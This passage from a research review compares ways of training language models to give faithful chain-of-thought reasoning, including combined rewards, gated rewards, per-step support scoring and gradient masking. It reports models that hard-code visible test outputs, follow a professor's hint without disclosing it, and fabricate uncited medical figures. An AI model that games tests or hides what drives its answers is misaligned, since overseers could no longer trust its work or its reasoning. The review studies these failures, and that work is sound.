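In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) used human labels instead. Using only whether the answer was wrong, they identified unfaithful chains with a score of 0.696, at least as good as any purpose-built measure. Among wrong answers, no purpose-built measure was detectably better than guessing. Like other human judgements of reasoning, these labels may partly reflect how plausible the reasoning seems.

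Failed transfer is just as ambiguous. Valid measures can disagree because they track different properties. Jia and colleagues point out that sufficiency, completeness and necessity are logically independent, so training could improve one and leave another unchanged. But a measure that is mostly noise would also fail to correlate with the others. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports that its new measure correlated at about 0.10 with contextual measures and 0.25 with unlearning, in a small comparison using Llama3.1-8B on LogiQA. The paper interprets these low correlations as a sign that the measure adds new information, but noise could also produce them.

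Sun's (2026) thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes the FaithMATE study. Sun accepts that the framework can map relationships between measures but cannot identify which is closest to true faithfulness. Sun also notes that current measures test the reasoning a model writes down, so they may miss other computation that led to the answer.

None of the six measures tests whether a model discloses a cue. Sun, Wang and colleagues left out the cue test because its results depend on how researchers detect an acknowledgement. Young (2026) demonstrated this problem by comparing three detectors in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. In other experiments, improvements do not seem to transfer reliably between causal dependence and disclosure. The version of REMUL trained to acknowledge cues scored lower on both early answering and added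 mistakes, and Yu, Chen and colleagues' early-answering reward reduced cue acknowledgement.

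## Ways of joining the two rewards and what they cost in accuracy

The eight experiments differed in whether and how they combined a faithfulness measure with a reward for good answers. Four used no task reward. Of the other four, *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) combined disrupted reasoning and correct answers in one loss, while Ferreira and colleagues changed the text that the reward model scored. REMUL trained for the two goals in turn, and Mendi and Bent multiplied the two rewards.

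| Experiment | Faithfulness signal | How it was joined to the task | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT | Replacing a step makes the answer less likely | Weighted loss on the correct answer | −9 to +7 points, −0.6 on average |
| Cheah and colleagues | The explanation mentions an insertion only if it changed the answer | No task reward | Not measured |
| Hase and Potts (CST) | A simulator predicts the answer to another input | No task reward | Usually −1 to −2 points |
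| Admoni and colleagues | The same prompt words drive answer and explanation | No task reward | Within about 1 point on training datasets, as low as −3.6 on others |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Removing a cue changes the answer | Disclaimer added before the reward model scores the response | +3.0 points on maths without the solution (plain reward: +1.0) |
| REMUL | Other models finish the reasoning with the same answer | Separate stages | +1.7 and +1.5 points (correctness reward alone: +2.7 and +3.1) |
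| *Why2Speak* | Shortening the reasoning changes the decision | Product | Macro-F1 from 0.536 to 0.500 or 0.549 (accuracy reward alone: 0.520) |
| FaithMATE | Five measures, one at a time | No task reward | +6.3 (DPO) and +7.8 (SFT) points on OpenBookQA, under 0.1 on LogiQA |

The accuracy figures have different baselines. Swaroop and colleagues compared LIFT with a model they had fine-tuned on correct answers, while most of the other figures are relative to the untrained model. REMUL looks less accurate only when compared with the version trained for correctness alone, so a loss of accuracy can go unnoticed in an experiment without that comparison.

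LIFT's average also obscures two large changes in Mistral-7B's accuracy, its loss on GSM8K and a 7-point gain on StrategyQA. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change, but on both benchmarks their published intervals for the two models don't overlap.

### One group of four responses

A small GRPO group shows how the ways of combining rewards differ. Suppose the model samples four rollouts, one for each combination of correct or wrong and faithful or unfaithful. Correctness and faithfulness each score 1 or 0. The sum adds the two scores. The product, taken from *Why2Speak*, is correctness × (1 + 0.3 × faithfulness). The gate gives 1 only if the rollout is both correct and faithful. The table gives the advantages, normalized by the standard deviation of the group's own rewards as in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026).

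| Rollout | Correctness only | Sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, unfaithful | 1.00 | 0 | 0.73 | −0.58 |
| Correct, faithful | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.24 | 1.73 |
| Wrong, faithful | −1.00 | 0 | −0.98 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, unfaithful | −1.00 | −1.41 | −0.98 | −0.58 |

With the sum, a correct answer with invented reasons gets the same reward as a wrong answer with honest ones, and training makes neither more nor less likely. If faithfulness adds 0.3 instead of 1, the advantages for correct answers are 1.25 with honest reasons and 0.67 with invented ones, and those for wrong answers are −0.67 and −1.25. Correctness then matters more than faithfulness, but a wrong answer still scores higher with honest reasons than with invented ones.

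Multiplying the two rewards still reinforces correct answers with unfaithful reasons, but less strongly than correct answers with faithful reasons. It treats wrong answers the same whether or not their reasons are faithful. This matters for disclosure because misleading cues often produce wrong answers. In the example about the temple-mound builders, both responses chose Hohokam because of the professor, but only one admitted it. The product and the gate give both responses a reward of 0, so neither trains the model to admit the professor's influence.

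The gate discourages a correct but unfaithful response as strongly as a wrong one. This works if the model can also reach correct answers faithfully, but if it rarely does, most groups of rollouts contain no response to reinforce. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time but only a tenth of its correct answers are faithful. Then 6% of rollouts pass the gate, and 61% of groups of eight contain no passing rollout.

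An outcome reward can also reinforce whatever kind of correct response is already common. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every correct rollout the same advantage, so a form of solution gets more total credit the more rollouts use it. The same applies to rationales. If, in a group of eight rollouts, five are correct with unfaithful rationales, one is correct with a faithful rationale and two are wrong, each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.58. The five unfaithful ones together get 2.89, five times as much as the faithful one.

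### A small bonus can become a large one

As with the *Why2Speak* bonus, dividing by the standard deviation can give a bonus more weight than its nominal size. Suppose all four answers are correct and two of the rationales are faithful. With a faithfulness bonus of b, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 + b and 1 + b. Their mean is 1 + b/2 and their standard deviation is b/2, so the advantages are

(1 − (1 + b/2)) / (b/2) = −1 and (1 + b − (1 + b/2)) / (b/2) = +1

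When every answer in a group is correct, the size of the bonus cancels out, so a bonus of 0.01 has the same effect as a bonus of 1. Either one separates a faithful rollout from an unfaithful one by 2. In a group with two wrong answers, a bonus of 0.01 separates the faithful correct rollout from the unfaithful correct one by only 0.02, a hundredth as much.

A developer who gives faithfulness a small weight to protect accuracy may therefore get much less protection than expected. As a model improves, more of its groups contain only correct answers, and in those groups faithfulness alone determines the update. If the faithfulness measure is noisy, small random differences in the score also produce full-sized advantages.

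Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, but this helps only when the bonus is about as small. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* sets the advantages to zero if all rewards are equal, but not if they are almost equal. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would stay proportional to the bonus. In this example, they would be −b/2 and +b/2.

When every answer in a group is wrong, the sum still reinforces the more faithful rollouts at full strength. The product and the gate instead give every rollout a reward of 0, which is the problem of identical rewards that Mendi and Bent ran into.

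### MedAgent-R1: no credit for unsupported answers

Several groups outside the eight experiments have tried stricter combinations. In their work, a statement is "faithful" if the supplied evidence supports it, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. For example, a model could answer from memory, then find a document that agrees and cite it accurately.

*MedVision* (2025) uses a product without the "1 +" for measurement tasks on medical images. The reward multiplies a score for intermediate estimates by a score for the final measurement, then adds a reward for the right format. If the intermediate score is 0, a perfect final number earns only the format reward. This is meant to stop a model from getting full credit for a number that doesn't fit its reasoning.

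Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, used a gate to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that searches medical sources before it answers. The model writes a summary of its evidence, and each claim must cite a passage it retrieved. Another model estimates the probability that the cited passage supports the claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, the support score F is the average of these probabilities. If any claim falls short, F is −0.5. The reward is

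reward = correct × gate + 0.5F + 0.2 × relevance − 0.1 × searches

The gate is 1 if F is positive and 0 otherwise. Relevance is the share of searches that found relevant passages. The last term is the number of searches divided by 8, capped at 1. It discourages the model from collecting passages until one happens to fit.

Suppose the model makes four searches, all relevant. A correct answer with an average support of 0.9 gets a reward of 1 + 0.45 + 0.2 − 0.05 = 1.60. If one claim lacks support, the same answer gets −0.10. A wrong answer with well-supported claims gets 0.60, more than a correct answer with one unsupported claim. In a group of four like the one above, the advantages would be −0.86 (correct, unsupported), 1.58 (correct, supported), 0.14 (wrong, supported) and −0.86 (wrong, unsupported). Because of the added terms, the model can still learn from a group in which no rollout passes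 the gate with a correct answer.

The table shows average accuracy on four medical benchmarks and the share of claims with no citation or with citations that did not support them.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Fabricated claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 69.6 | 16.5 |
| SFT, then correctness reward | 74.6 | 31.8 |
| SFT, then full reward without the gate | 75.0 | 12.8 |
| SFT, then full reward | 75.1 | 4.7 |

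The correctness reward nearly doubled fabrication while raising accuracy by 5 points. The full reward cut fabrication to 4.7% with no detectable loss of accuracy, since the three reinforcement learning versions differed in accuracy by about as much as repeated runs of the same version. A different judge model measured fabrication, and physicians agreed with it on 91% of sampled claims. A 14-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

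One question concerns a man with newly diagnosed diabetes who has had a heart attack. Both trained versions correctly recommend metformin with empagliflozin. The version trained only for correctness adds, without a citation, that empagliflozin reduced major cardiovascular events by 38%. In the trial, empagliflozin reduced those events by 14% and cardiovascular deaths by 38%. The version trained with the full reward looks up the trial and reports the figure correctly.

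The gate may have lowered accuracy so little partly because fine-tuning had already taught the model to produce responses that passed. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 38,000 examples that they had filtered for both correct answers and supported claims. Raising the weight on support from 0.5 to 1 lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 74.1%, and the model began to hedge.

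The loss in accuracy is larger when the searches fail. With the retrieved text removed, the fully trained model got 54.6% of 800 questions right, compared with 67.8% for the model trained only for correctness. With irrelevant passages in place of the real ones, the figures were 58.5% and 69.4%. Chen and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the full reward makes the model use what it retrieves, so its answers depend more on the evidence. The results don't show that the answers depend on the written summary, and the paper acknowledges that its method enforces grounding in evidence, not causal faithfulness.

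### GRACE and FaithRL: scoring each step

Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, scored individual reasoning steps and added the result to the task reward:

reward = format + answer score + share of supported steps

The format term is −1 if the response lacks numbered steps or a final answer, and 0 otherwise. The answer term measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. A 4-billion-parameter model judges whether the supplied text supports each step. The next table compares training on the format and answer terms alone with training on the full sum.

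| Model | Answer score, logic questions | Answer score, multi-document questions | Supported steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.5 → 56.0 | 39.1 → 40.1 | 63.6 → 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.2 → 72.3 | 53.8 → 55.2 | 77.7 → 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5 → 73.9 | 60.2 → 63.5 | 76.1 → 79.1 |

Adding the step reward improved every score. The gains in answer scores are stronger evidence than the gains in supported steps, because the measure of supported steps is not independent of the reward. Qwen3.5-27B, which produced the supported-step scores in the last column, was also one of three models that labelled the step checker's training data. Scores from a second judge, from the Gemma family, also improved, but a Gemma model had helped label that data too.

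Pham and colleagues distinguish this kind of support from faithfulness to the model's own process, and one of their examples shows why. Under the principle in the example, it is fraud to sell an item you know is defective while telling the buyer it is sound. Wilton sells a bicycle without knowing much about its condition. The model first writes that the sale fits the principle, then writes that Wilton didn't know about the defect and reaches the right answer. The first step counts as unsupported, so this response would get half of the step reward, although it may be an accurate record of how the model revised its conclusion.

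A reward for the share of supported steps also invites padding, since a model can repeat facts from the text. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, ran into this problem with a method called FaithRL, which scores each sentence separately. In ordinary GRPO every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a correct answer also reinforces any false sentence that came before it. FaithRL instead assigns rewards as follows:

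- If the answer is wrong, every part of the response gets −1.
- If the answer is correct, the answer gets +1, each supported sentence gets +1 and each unsupported sentence gets −1.
- A supported sentence loses 0.2 for each time the reasoning has returned to the same earlier sentence in nearly the same words, but its score cannot fall below 0 this way. A separate penalty discourages repeated phrases.

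FaithRL rewards supported sentences only when the answer is correct, the reverse of MedAgent-R1, which rewards a correct answer only when the claims have support.

FaithRL also cuts the reasoning just before the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from there. The original and the new version both go into the training group. They share a beginning, so any difference in their rewards comes from what follows the cut.

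On five question-answering benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B's average answer score was 69.3 before training, 69.9 after GRPO with a correctness reward and 73.7 after FaithRL. The share of its answers that the text supported fell from 90.1% to 81.8% with GRPO and rose to 91.5% with FaithRL. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had an answer score of 44.9 before training, 38.7 after GRPO and 62.3 after FaithRL. GRPO lowered this model's score even though it rewarded correct answers, so it is a weak baseline for judging FaithRL's much larger lead here.

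Most of the DeepSeek model's gain in support depended on adding second attempts to the sentence rewards. Before training, 66.2% of its answers had support. Training with the sentence rewards raised this to 67.2% without second attempts and 79.8% with them, compared with 77.3% for plain GRPO.

### Leaving the reward alone

Jia and colleagues avoid having to balance two rewards. Their model writes its responses and earns an ordinary outcome reward, and the advantages are the usual ones. What they change is the update that follows, so that the model learns less from the shortcut between prompt and answer. They tested four methods:

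- The update mask prevents the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while GRPO computes the update. It must then rely on the chain of thought.
- The gradient mask leaves that computation unchanged but blocks learning through the direct link from prompt to answer.
- CoT Gradient lets only the tokens in the chain of thought contribute directly to the change in the model's weights.
- FACT (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training) disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt during the update. It shifts each number by a small amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

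disturbance = ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

The disturbance makes shortcuts from the prompt less reliable, which should favour answers that draw on the chain of thought.

The first test used arithmetic problems with a professor's guess in the prompt. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could reach about 75% accuracy by copying it. With ordinary GRPO, a small Gemma model followed wrong guesses more and more often but rarely wrote the guess in its reasoning. All four methods made the guess appear in the reasoning more often, and CoT Gradient also improved accuracy when the guess was wrong.

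This measure of disclosure is weak because it only checks whether the reasoning contains the guessed number. When the guess is right, reasoning that correctly works out the answer contains that number too. Jia and colleagues therefore also changed the guess in either the prompt or the reasoning. During ordinary GRPO, the answer became increasingly sensitive to the prompt. After training with either mask or CoT Gradient, the answer was about as sensitive to the reasoning as to the prompt, or more sensitive to the reasoning. The results for FACT were less consistent.

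In the second experiment, models repaired faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests they could see. They learned to cheat by listing the expected outputs. Their programs passed nearly all the visible tests, but those from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model passed only about 32% of the hidden tests, regardless of training method. The reasoning often revealed the cheating after training with the update mask, CoT Gradient or FACT, but almost never did after training with ordinary GRPO or the gradient mask.

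In the printed examples of this disclosure, the model writes that the program doesn't handle an empty list, then presents a "corrected version" that consists of the listed outputs. A reader can see the cheating, but the model never writes that it is cheating. All these methods favour reasoning that contains whatever the answer needs, and the simplest way to provide that is to draft the answer in the reasoning. Such a draft also makes the answer easy to predict, so it improves the sufficiency score without showing how the model arrived at the answer.

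The third test used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics without hints, with wrong hints added only after training. CoT Gradient matched ordinary GRPO's accuracy on questions without hints. Both versions followed wrong hints about equally often. After CoT Gradient, about 90% of the responses that followed a wrong hint at least reflected it in their reasoning, while that rate declined under ordinary GRPO. The two masks needed too much compute to test at this size, because the compute they use grows with the square of the text's length.

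Changing the update made shortcuts more visible without a measured loss of accuracy, but it mostly did not stop the model from using them. Jia and colleagues note that their methods could be combined with a faithfulness reward.

### When the goals conflict

When the supplied text contains the answer, correct answers tend to come with better-supported reasoning. Before FaithRL training, 21% of the DeepSeek model's sentences were unsupported when its answer was correct and 41% when it was wrong. Rewarding supported steps therefore also tends to reward correct answers. This may be why simply adding the two rewards worked in GRACE but not in REMUL, where reasoning can lead other models to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one. GRACE also weighted its two rewards equally, while REMUL's joint reward gave more weight to matching. Support and correctness no longer go together when the text doesn't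 contain the answer, as MedAgent-R1's results without retrieved passages show.

Causal dependence conflicts with accuracy when the training signal favours following a false step. LIFT lowered accuracy on GSM8K, where writing out its reasoning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 8% to 50%, and increased accuracy on StrategyQA, where writing out its reasoning raised the model's accuracy only from 72% to 77%. These results don't fit the idea that a conflict also arises wherever the model can answer without reasoning, because it would have to give up a reliable shortcut. Perhaps training on disrupted reasoning does the most harm on tasks where the model most needs correct reasoning.

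Rewarding disclosure should conflict least with accuracy, because a model can name an influence without changing its answer. CST's small accuracy losses may come from its lack of a correctness reward. Faithfulness and accuracy conflict when the reward also discourages using the cue and the cue is usually right. In Jia and colleagues' arithmetic test, a model that could not solve the problems would lose most of its accuracy if it stopped copying the professor's guess, but none if it kept copying the guess and said so.
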